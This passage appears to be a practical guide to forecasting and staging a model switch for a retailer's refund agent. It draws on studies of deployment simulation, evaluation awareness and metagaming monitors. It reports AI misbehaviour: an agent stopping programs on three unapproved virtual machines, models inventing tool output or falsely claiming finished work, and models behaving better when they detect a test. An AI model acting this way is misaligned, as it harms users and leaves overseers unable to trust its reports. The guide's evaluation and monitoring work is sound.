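4. Fix the grader's instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The rate it finds in the new replies is the forecast for live use.
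5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the rates.

The study applied next-step replay to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate, graphic violence and help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Another is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web.

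Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first, Challenging Prompts, reuses past failures and covers only nine categories of disallowed content. The researchers used results from three earlier models to convert its scores into live rates. The second assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as it was with the old one. This takes almost no work, so a replay is worth running as a forecast only if it is more accurate.

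The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results.

### Where the forecasts worked

The easier test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a misbehaviour will become more or less common. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, for example, the simulation correctly predicted that hateful replies would become more common, but it underestimated the increase. The rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 in live use and from 14.3 to 25.1 in the simulation.

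Across the three releases, a category covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any of the hard prompts. Without those three cases, the gap narrows to 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

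Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of forecast and live rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

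That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that correctly identifies the common ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's live rates.

### Where they failed

The simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the live result. If a misbehaviour occurs in K of N live replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

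score = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse.

Replay improved on the old rate mainly where rates had changed. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer to the live rate than the old rate was in 8. In the other 9 categories it was closer in only 3, because the old rate was already nearly right. A company finds out which rates have changed only after release, so it can't choose the better method for each category in advance.

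The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method as it stands.

The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first looked. After seeing the live results, Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake that had made this baseline look worse. The simulation still predicted rates better in six of nine categories, but they no longer treat the result as confirming their hypothesis. The forecasts of 6 March, the only ones made entirely before release, did not clearly beat either baseline.

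For the retailer, the sensible response is to combine the incumbent's live record with the replay. It can run both models in the test copy and apply the ratio between them to the incumbent's live rate:

forecast = incumbent's live rate × candidate's replay rate / incumbent's replay rate

Suppose the incumbent fails on 3% of live refunds and 4% in the copy, and the candidate fails on 2% in the copy. The forecast for the candidate's live failure rate is then 2% × 3/4, or 1.5%. This assumes the copy distorts both models' results by the same factor, which may be wrong. The same formula raises the harassment forecast in OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4 from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the live rate of 63.4. But it makes the forecast worse in four of the nine categories for which both simulated rates are available.

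### Separating the test environment from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live system, or because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations after the release. If a behaviour's rate in the rerun differs from its live rate, the difference comes from the environment, apart from chance. The rest of the forecast's error is the difference between the rerun rate and the original forecast, which comes from the change of conversations.

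The two errors multiply:

forecast / live rate = (forecast / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / live rate)

Suppose a misbehaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in live use, 10 times when the model reruns its own conversations, and 15 times in the forecast. Then

15/30 = 15/10 × 10/30

The environment cuts the predicted rate to a third of the true rate, and the old conversations raise it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the true rate.

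In OpenAI's data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the test replies differently from the live system, a problem they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, gives a later median environment error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

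Before forecasting anything, the retailer can check its test environment by having the incumbent model repeat its recorded tasks there. Suppose 6 of 200 recorded refunds failed. When the incumbent repeats all 200 in the test environment, 4 of those 6 fail again, and 10 that originally succeeded now fail. A split at least as uneven as 10 new failures and 2 new successes would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If the traces show that timeouts in the dummy payment service caused 8 of the 10 new failures, the retailer should repair the service and rerun both models.

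### The objection that the old model wrote the history

A common objection to replay is that it tests the new model on conversations the old model shaped. In a long conversation about a refund, the old model has already chosen which questions to ask and what to promise. The new model may pick up the old one's manner or inherit its mistakes. The customer was also replying to the old model, and might have written something different to the new one.

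The rerun of GPT-5.4 tested this directly by replacing conversations with GPT-5.2 with conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The new conversations contained GPT-5.4's own earlier replies and reflected any change in how users behaved. No category's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. The age of the sample may matter as much as which model wrote the earlier replies. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

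I think this answers most of the objection for ordinary chat between closely related models. It answers much less of it for a new model from another provider, or for one that can use tools the old one didn't have. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such jumps in capability. A factor of 2.5 is also a lot on a critical path, where it could mean five wrong refunds a week instead of two.

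The retailer can avoid part of the problem by starting the candidate at the customer's first message in the resettable copy, so that the conversation contains nothing the incumbent wrote. The retailer still can't reproduce how customers will adapt to the new model over several months.

### When a model recognises a test

A model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested when it is given replayed work than when it is given a test written from scratch. A model that does recognise this, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in live work, and the results will then make it look safer than it is.

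Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from live use or a test. Second, a monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", which OpenAI defines in a separate post as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. A model that obeys a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it cannot tell whether it is being tested.

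| Measure | Live conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The detector labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for live ones. On all three measures, the replayed rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates. The detector relied mainly on obvious clues in traditional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it wrongly labelled a live conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

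The detector's score measures only how much a conversation looks like a test, not whether the model behaved differently because of it. Someone testing whether a candidate model would misuse a refund tool still has good reason to prefer replayed requests to invented ones, because replayed requests don't reveal to the model that it's being tested.

The retailer's copy could spoil this advantage if it contains clues that it is a test, such as customers called "Test User 14", an order table with nine rows or a mail server named "sandbox". To find them, the retailer can mix live traces with traces of the same model running in the copy, and ask another model to pick out the tests and explain its choices. The retailer should then remove the clues, but keep the network blocks and dummy payments even if the model notices them.

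### Coding agents and simulated tools

The results above cover single chat replies. To study agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the company's coding agent, Codex. The original sessions ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each. A second model simulated the tools, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could have caused the damage the test was meant to predict.

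The simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could give an identical call the same result
- the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy where it could run commands
- a searchable store of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulator's realism by trying to pick the real final turn when shown the real and simulated turns in random order. It mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Each aid helped on its own.

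This measures realism, which isn't the same as accurate prediction. A simulated reply can look right while the state behind it is wrong, as Liu and colleagues found with simulated tools. A judge's failure to tell simulated sessions from real ones is also informative only if the judge is capable enough. In the tests for the GPT-5.6 card, where the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, the simulated session passed for the real one only 42% of the time. The sessions had also changed, so the simulator hadn't necessarily become worse.

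When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real internal use ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This is evidence that the simulated environment is realistic, but it doesn't test whether replayed work can predict a new model's behaviour.

### Whether the later forecasts came true

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026, forecast that 0.056% of the model's replies in ChatGPT would count as possible harassment before other safeguards took effect. By July, GPT-5.5 had been in use for more than two months, long enough to check the card's forecasts. But OpenAI did not score the ChatGPT forecasts, because it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Its July section on coding agents doesn't score the earlier coding-agent forecasts either.

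The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol's coding work was more accurate. The simulation predicted that the model would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's internal use. In one case, an employee had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the programs running on them. Some unsaved work may have been lost. A refund agent would make the same kind of mistake if it couldn't find an order and refunded a similar one instead. OpenAI gives no figures for how closely the forecast matched, so this evidence is encouraging but limited.

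A new model can also do worse in tests without doing worse in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August versions of the models, describes a test in which simulated users tried to provoke bad replies about self-harm over long conversations. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with an earlier ChatGPT model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but online experiments showed no increase in bad replies. The test may have found a real weakness that ordinary users rarely trigger.

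Given OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.5, the retailer should also keep the old version of its test system whenever it makes improvements. It can then run the old version after the switch to score the old forecast.

### Using public conversations instead of private logs

Because few organisations have OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with older ChatGPT models. Users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

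Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is surprisingly accurate for conversations two or three years old, but not nearly accurate enough for choosing a model.

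Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) included two more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found a similar rise, from 3.6 to 4.0 times. The error rose most for replies that conceal uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, because without the reasoning, a grader can't tell whether a confident answer conceals uncertainty.

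Public chats are a poor substitute for agent logs. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model has completed. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. These conversations would not help the retailer forecast wrong refunds. If it had no agent logs, it would do better to start from requests its call-centre staff had handled.

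### What the retailer can copy

The retailer can follow all five steps with a few hundred tasks because it is looking for failures in perhaps 2% of tasks, whereas OpenAI was looking for behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 replies. The retailer also doesn't need the model's reasoning for much of the grading, because its graders work from the payment records, messages and tool calls. This may become more important, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

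The retailer can't match OpenAI's precision. Suppose the candidate fails on 4 of 200 order queries in the replay. The forecast failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. After the switch, reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen live queries and find 35 failures, or 3.5%. The live rate is 1.75 times the forecast but well within the interval, so the retailer has little reason to distrust its replay. If reviewers had found 90 failures, or 9%, the retailer would need to look for the cause, starting with the test copy.

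The retailer should write the incumbent's live failure rate next to each forecast and score both the same way. If the incumbent had failed on 3.4% of live queries, assuming no change would have been the better forecast this time. One release isn't enough to show which method is better, but after several the retailer will know how far off its replay forecasts tend to be. It will also have a list of failures that appeared only in live work, which it can add to the challenge set.

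## Moving the model into live work in stages

Replay can't show how customers will respond to the candidate, or what the candidate will do after a real payment has gone out. The retailer can learn this only from live work, and it can limit any damage by giving the candidate a little more freedom at a time. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes the same approach for ordinary software. Almost all updates to Google's services spread gradually, with checks along the way. A new version might start on a few machines, which engineers watch before they install it more widely.

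The five stages below give the model more freedom by assigning it more tasks and letting it do more without asking.

| Stage | What the candidate may do | What the stage shows for the first time | Move up if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Look things up in live systems, while none of its changes or messages take effect | Behaviour on today's requests, data and tool delays | Results are close to the replay forecast | It fails far more often than forecast |
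| Approved drafts | Prepare changes and messages for a person to approve | What it does after a real change, and how customers reply | Its drafts meet the standard before anyone corrects them | A draft contains a disqualifying error |
| Canary | Act alone on a small random share of tasks that staff can undo | Results without a reviewer | It stays within the agreed margin of the incumbent | It crosses a limit set in advance |
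| Wider use with limits | Act alone on most tasks of one type, under caps | Rare requests and peak load | The controls due for removal have had little to stop | It causes a disqualifying event, or a cap prevents one |
| Unattended critical path | Pay refunds at once, within permanent caps | Errors that nobody can cancel in time | There is no further stage, and random checks continue | It causes one disqualifying event |

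Each task type moves separately. The retailer's plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Order queries | Account changes | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 140 a day | 50 a day | All 100 a day |
| Approved drafts | The first 100 replies | 50 a day | 50 a day, with the incumbent drafting the other 50 |
| Canary | 70 a day (5%) | 50 a day (10%), delivery addresses only | 10 a day under $50, each held for a day before payment |
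| Wider use with limits | 95% | All except changes of email address | All under $50, each held for a day |
| Unattended | Already at full use | Staff still approve email changes | All, paid at once, up to $5,000 a day |

Staff still handle email changes because a wrong one can give a stranger control of an account. Refunds can enter the canary stage only because holding them for a day makes them reversible.

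Some work may never reach the last row. Ankit Jain, a co-founder of the software company Wingify, described a similar sequence to Financial Express. New agent features start with recommendations, then move to supervised actions and then to autonomy within strict limits, though he said that "some capabilities never graduate."

Moving a model to the next stage needs more scrutiny if it handles refunds than if it answers order queries. AWS recommends automated checks for low-risk changes and a review by experts and business owners for high-risk ones. It warns that a company with a single process for all changes will either delay trivial ones or approve dangerous ones too easily. For refunds, the person responsible for the refund budget should approve each stage.

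### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the harness sends the candidate model a copy of a live request while the current model handles the original. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* places shadow tests above tests of single components, tool connections and whole workflows, because they catch behaviour that a test environment can't reproduce. For the retailer, that includes half-finished orders and temporary slowdowns in a courier's system.

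Some gateways can copy requests to a second model. LiteLLM's *A/B Testing* documentation describes a gateway that returns the main model's reply as soon as it is ready, while a "silent" model answers the same request in the background. The gateway marks the background calls in its logs, so a company can separate their cost.

This method copies one model request at a time, which suits chat better than agents. By the incumbent's third call on the kettle refund, the copied request already contains the order and the returns policy that the incumbent looked up, so the candidate only chooses the next step in the incumbent's run, as in the one-step replay. To get complete runs, the retailer has to copy the customer's original message in the harness and let the candidate make its own lookups through a read-only connection.

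Even then, the run is real only up to the first write, an action that would change something. Suppose the candidate checks who the customer is, finds the order and requests a $40 refund. The harness records the request without carrying it out, so the candidate gets no confirmation. The harness could return an invented one, but everything the candidate did afterwards would be hypothetical. The same problem arises when the candidate writes to the customer, who sees and replies to only the incumbent's message. A shadow run can therefore cover a simple order query in full, but only the start of a refund.

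The two models can also interfere with each other. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that copied traffic is a poor guide to risk in systems that store changes, because the supposedly separate copies can influence one another. If the incumbent refunds the kettle first, the candidate gets an order already marked as refunded. The same thing happens in a late replay. The harness therefore has to give the candidate the order as it stood when the customer wrote.

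Each shadowed task runs on two models, which roughly doubles its cost if their prices are similar. If a candidate run costs $0.15, shadowing all 2,000 tasks adds $300 a day, while shadowing only the 290 in the plan adds $43.50. The extra lookups also put more load on the order database. If the candidate comes from a new provider, the retailer needs a contract that covers customer data before it copies any messages to that provider.

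### Drafts that a person approves

In the second stage, the candidate prepares each refund and a staff member approves, edits or rejects it. Approved refunds are actually paid, so the candidate receives a real confirmation, finishes the task and handles the customer's next message.

The approval also changes what the retailer measures. Suppose the candidate drafts 1,000 refunds, 30 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 27. Customers receive three wrong refunds, a failure rate of 0.3%. Without reviewers, they would have received 30, or 3%. The retailer has to base promotion on the 3%, so it needs to grade the candidate's original drafts.

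People also tend to check less carefully after a long series of correct drafts. If the reviewers' catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, they will reject 18 of the 30 wrong drafts and approve the other 12. The candidate will appear to have improved because rejections have dropped by a third, but wrong payments will have quadrupled.

The retailer can measure the reviewers' attention by planting drafts with known errors, which the harness blocks even if somebody approves them. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and reject 18 real drafts for errors, the estimated number of wrong drafts is

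18 ÷ (30/50) = 30

This assumes that planted errors are about as easy to spot as real ones, which may not be true. A second person can test this by checking a random sample of approved drafts. Reviewers should also see the lookups behind each draft, because "refund $40 to this customer" looks the same whether or not the candidate model checked who was writing.

For every task, the log should include:

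- the model and configuration, and the stage at the time
- the candidate's original draft, the final version and the reason for any edit
- how long the reviewer spent on it
- every action that the harness blocked, and what the candidate did next
- later events, such as a second complaint, a reversed change or a dispute with the bank

The reason for an edit matters because changing $400 to $40 is more serious than softening the tone of a message. The $400 draft is a near miss, an error that would have done damage if a person or a rule hadn't stopped it. If the median review time falls from 90 seconds to 8, the reviewers have probably stopped reading the lookups.

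### A canary on reversible tasks

A canary is a small share of live work that the new version does for real. Google's feature switches typically cover 1% to 10% of users in a canary. AWS (2021) gives 10% of requests as the usual maximum, in comments to the US standards agency NIST that reprint its guide to automated releases.

The retailer needs separate results for each model. Google gives the example of a release that fails on 20% of requests but adds only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate, because it receives 5% of the traffic. Suppose the incumbent fails on 5% of order queries, and the candidate handles 70 of the 1,400 queries and fails on 20% of them. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.75%, which nobody is likely to notice, while separate results make the difference between 5% and 20% obvious.

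**Random assignment.** If staff chose the canary's tasks, they would probably pick simple ones, making the candidate look better than it is. The harness can instead convert each customer number into a random-looking number from 0 to 99, which stays the same for that customer, and send the candidate all tasks from customers who get 0 to 4. OpenAI's *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion*, a guide for start-ups, recommends assigning at random and keeping everything except the model the same. It describes how HyperWrite, which makes a writing assistant, tested whether a cheaper model would bring in noticeably fewer paying customers. This was a non-inferiority test, the kind the retailer might use for account changes.

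A task stays in the candidate's results even if an employee or another model finishes it. Otherwise, failing early on difficult tasks could improve the candidate's score.

When a customer's case moves between models, the log can attribute a failure to the wrong one. For example, the new model might promise a refund on Monday, and the current model might refuse it when the customer follows up on Tuesday. The log would record the failure against the current model, although the new model caused it. Google describes the same problem with consecutive requests from one user, and advises keeping each piece of work in one group from start to finish.

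Running both models side by side exposes them to the same outside events. If the retailer instead switched every customer on a Monday and compared that week with the one before, a courier strike after the switch could make a better model look worse. A side-by-side comparison can still miss problems that affect both models. If the candidate makes so many lookups that the order database slows down, both models get worse together and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well. For example, the retailer might require that 95% of customers get a reply within a minute, whichever model writes it.

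As in the replay, everything except the model should stay fixed, so the retailer shouldn't change its returns policy or run a second canary during the test.

### Failures that raise no alarm

AWS's guide describes releases that nobody watches, in which an alarm triggers a rollback if too many requests fail, responses slow down or processor use climbs too high. This works well for ordinary software. Slack reports that many automatic rollbacks limited the effect on customers to less than 10 minutes. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

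An agent can fail without triggering any of these alarms. If it refunds $400 for a $40 kettle, the payment tool reports success in the normal time, and the customer has little reason to complain. Other failures show up late. A customer may not notice a wrong delivery address until ten days later, when the parcel hasn't arrived.

*When Startup Checks Lie* (Cai, 2026) describes an upgrade to the software that runs Cai's personal agent. The upgrade installed cleanly and passed its immediate health checks but performed worse in real use, so he went back to the old version. The model hadn't changed, but a new model can also pass such checks and then perform worse. The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* summarises another team's account of a system that turns questions into data requests. Two upgrades of Claude Sonnet had gone smoothly, but after the third, the model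 put data for other fields into a description field. Among other problems, some reports used the wrong filters without warning. This second-hand summary is weak evidence on the details, but it is a reason not to count earlier smooth upgrades as tests of the next one.

The retailer needs alarms based on outcomes. Each hour, a program can compare every refund with the price of the order, and people can grade a random sample of each day's runs. The retailer should also track repeat contacts, reopened cases and bank disputes for each model. A task should count towards promotion only after enough time has passed for a failure to surface, so the length of a stage depends partly on how long the slowest kind of failure takes to appear.

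Commercial measures can't replace these checks. Fortune reported in October 2024 that Intercom had moved Fin, its customer-service agent, from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude. Intercom's Traynor said the company had checked millions of answers to see which model resolved the highest percentage, and Fin went on to resolve 51% on average. According to a promotional case study by Anthropic, Intercom tests every change against its live baseline for accuracy, satisfaction and quality as well as resolution. The additional measures make sense because a customer mistakenly refunded $400 for a $40 kettle probably counts as a resolved case.

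Intercom can also send each query to the model that suits it, according to a case study by OpenAI, which has the same interest in promoting its product. When Intercom built a feature for multi-step jobs such as refunds and account changes, it expected to need a reasoning model, but in testing GPT-4.1 was as reliable, and it was faster and cheaper.

### Wider use and its limits

When the candidate takes over most of a task type, it meets rare requests that a canary of 50 a day may have missed. Limits in the harness cap the damage from any fault that nobody has noticed yet:

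largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

If the retailer can accept a loss of $6,000, and its staff may take two days to notice a fault, the retailer should cap the candidate's payouts at $3,000 a day. If staff can notice faults sooner, the retailer can set a higher cap for the same risk.

The payment tool's cap should apply to the total for each order, so that an agent can't get around it by splitting a payment. Account changes need a limit on their number, because a mistake such as a wrong address has no monetary amount to cap. Model spending needs a limit for each run and each day. When the agent reaches any of these limits, the task should go to staff, and a person should read the trace.

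Before removing a control, the retailer should count the mistakes it has stopped. Suppose that during the one-day hold, staff cancelled 9 of the candidate's 600 refunds because the customer wasn't owed the money, and none of the incumbent's last 600. Without the hold, the candidate's rate of wrong payments would have been 1.5 percentage points higher than the incumbent's. At $50 per mistake, a difference of 1 percentage point wipes out the retailer's saving, so the hold stays. The calculation also depends on how carefully staff check the held payments.

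If the refunds reach the last stage, the candidate pays them at once and nobody has a chance to cancel. The caps remain, and each day staff still read perhaps ten paid refunds chosen at random.

### Rolling back

The retailer should decide what will trigger a rollback before each stage begins. A disqualifying event stops the candidate on that task type immediately. For ordinary failures, the retailer can set a daily limit. If the candidate handles 70 order queries a day and matches the incumbent's 5% failure rate, it has only about a 0.3% chance of failing ten or more in a day. If its true failure rate is 20%, the chance is about 92%. Ten failures in a day is therefore a reasonable trigger, as long as the retailer grades all 70 queries.

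A program can act on clear signals, and AWS notes that its automatic rollback has often started before the engineer on duty responds. Other signals need judgement, so the retailer should name one person on each shift who can stop the candidate without asking permission, preferably someone other than the person who campaigned for the switch. When GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, changes a model, its *Model Migration Process* makes the team that owns each AI feature accountable for monitoring and incidents. AWS also avoids starting releases at night or at weekends, when engineers take longer to respond, and many of its teams avoid Fridays too.

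GitLab can go back to the old model by turning off a feature flag, a setting that controls which users get the new model. It removes the flag once the new model is stable. For refunds, I would keep the flag for as long as the provider offers the old model.

Rolling back to the incumbent can also fail. An AWS article on rollback gives the example of a new version that starts compressing the data it stores, which the old version then can't read. The retailer could have the same problem with notes on open cases. If the candidate writes "approved, awaiting photo" and the incumbent treats "approved" as an instruction to pay, a rollback will cause wrong refunds. Before each release, the team behind Amazon's DynamoDB database deliberately rolls the software back and tests it, according to their paper, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2022). The retailer can rehearse a rollback by moving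 some of the canary's open cases back to the incumbent on a quiet morning.

The team should also keep testing the incumbent model, because tools and instructions may change in ways that no longer suit it while it sits unused. The team can leave 5% of order queries with the incumbent and rerun the open test tasks each week. Even an unchanged snapshot can start to perform worse. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 produced lower-quality answers or problems with tool calls, according to an incident notice that Willison quotes. Anthropic had changed the software that serves the model, and later reversed the change.

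Rollbacks appear to be common. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by the vendor Sinch in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a deployed agent. The figure combines brief reversals with permanent closures, so it is weak evidence of how often a new model was at fault.

Switching models doesn't recover refunds that have already been paid. If the retailer discovers an address fault after three days, it has to review all 150 account changes the candidate made in that time, not just the four that customers complained about. It can do this if the log records the old value and which model made each change. For each tool, the retailer should write down beforehand how to undo an action and how long that remains possible. Staff can correct an address until the parcel leaves and cancel a refund during the hold. After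 that, they may have to send a replacement or write off the money.

### A fallback from another provider

If the new model and the current one come from the same provider, one incident can affect both. *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5* (2025) records a problem on 19 December that also affected Anthropic's interface for business customers. The company posted the first notice at 04:34 UTC, had a fix in place by 07:48 and declared the incident over at 13:52.

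Photoroom's *Our Setup for A/B Testing LLMs with Millions of Users* describes how the photo-editing company looks up a main model and a fallback for every request. Its example pairs a Google model with an OpenAI one. The fallback needs the same tests as any other model before it handles a type of task, and those tests would be expensive for refunds.

The retailer may not need the fallback for refunds. Suppose its provider were completely unavailable for nine hours, a worse failure than the one in December. If requests arrived evenly through the day, about 525 order queries and 38 refunds would come in. At six minutes each, staff could handle the refunds in about four hours, so the refunds can wait in a queue while the fallback answers the order queries. A half-finished refund should go to staff instead of the fallback, because its payment may already have gone out.

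## How long to wait before trusting the model

The retailer's staged plan leaves open how many days the candidate should spend at each stage. Time alone proves little. If a canary happens to receive no refunds for a month, the retailer has waited a month and learned nothing about refunds. A wait is useful because of what happens during it, and three things take time:

- **Exposure:** the candidate has to handle enough relevant tasks under observation.
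- **The business cycle:** the retailer's own work has to pass through its usual variations, such as weekends and month-ends.
- **Early faults:** the provider and its other customers need time to find defects in a new model or in the software that serves it.

The three waiting periods run at the same time, so the total wait is as long as the longest one. None of the guides, studies or incident reports cited so far supports a single number of days for every use.

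### Turning runs into days

The number of runs comes from the retailer's tolerance for failure, as calculated earlier. Converting it into days takes one formula:

days = runs needed / (tasks per day × share observed)

The table applies it to the retailer's 100 refunds a day, rounding up to whole days. The rows for ruling out a failure rate assume that no refund fails.

| Aim | Refunds needed | All 100 a day | 50 approved drafts a day | 5% canary |
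|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of refunds | 149 | 2 days | 3 days | 30 days |
| Rule out a failure rate of 1% | 299 | 3 days | 6 days | 60 days |
| Rule out 0.125%, the break-even increase | 2,396 | 24 days | 48 days | 480 days |
| Rule out 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 days | 60 days | 599 days |

A canary release that sends 5% of traffic to the new model is a slow way to find problems with refunds. If the model handles 35 refunds in the first week and gets one in 50 wrong on average, there is about an even chance that the retailer will see no failures that week.

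The share observed includes only work that a person or program grades, so it may be smaller than the share the candidate handles. If the candidate handles all 100 refunds each day but staff grade only ten, and no program can check the rest, grading 299 refunds takes 30 days instead of three.

A small canary gives the retailer more time to react to mistakes, but it doesn't lower the error rate. A candidate that fails on 2% of refunds will make about six mistakes in 299, whether those refunds take three days or 60. But if a mistake takes ten days to come to light, a candidate handling 100 refunds a day will have made about 20 mistakes by the time anyone hears of the first, compared with about one at five refunds a day.

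Having a person approve each draft avoids this problem, because the reviewer can stop each mistake while the evidence builds up quickly. But reviewing 2,995 drafts at six minutes each takes about 300 hours of staff time.

Rare tasks need a separate count. If 2% of refunds involve two gift cards, the retailer sees two of them a day even if it observes every refund, so collecting 299 takes 150 days. It would do better to leave those refunds with staff.

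### Outcomes that arrive late

Some failures appear long after the run has ended. A chargeback is a card payment that the customer's bank reverses after a dispute. If the candidate wrongly declines a refund, the customer may go to the bank without writing to the retailer again, and the retailer finds out weeks later. The last task in the test needs time for its outcome to arrive, so

wait = days of exposure + longest usual delay before an outcome is known

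The retailer should take the delay from its own records. Suppose disputes arrive up to 60 days after a request, spread evenly over that period. Suppose also that the candidate handles ten refund requests a day for 30 days, and that six of these 300 requests will end in a dispute.

| Days since the start | Disputes received, on average | Apparent dispute rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 4.5 | 1.5% |
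| 90 | 6 | 2% |

On day 30 the average request is 15 days old, so three quarters of the disputes are still to come. The incumbent's older requests have had more time to be disputed, so a comparison made that day would make the candidate look better than it is. The retailer can compare the models fairly by counting only disputes that arrive within, say, 30 days of each request, and leaving out requests that are not yet 30 days old.

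A team often doesn't have to wait for customer disputes to learn that the candidate model wrongly declined a refund. If staff read every refund request the model declines, they can see the same day whether the customer was owed money. The team can then use later disputes to check whether the reviewers missed any mistakes.

### The retailer's own calendar

A candidate model can handle thousands of refunds without getting any of the work that comes up only once a month or once a year. If live observation starts on Monday 12 October, the first weekend comes after five days, the first month-end comes after 19, and January returns start after 81.

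The retailer can let the candidate handle ordinary refunds before January, and can also test it on last January's refunds if it has the logs. When the gift returns start to arrive, only the candidate's drafts for those need staff approval, until it has handled enough of them.

### What happened to models in their first weeks

The day counts in the table below are based on dates in the providers' statements, except in the GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 rows, which use secondary accounts. The table includes some older models because the same faults affected them.

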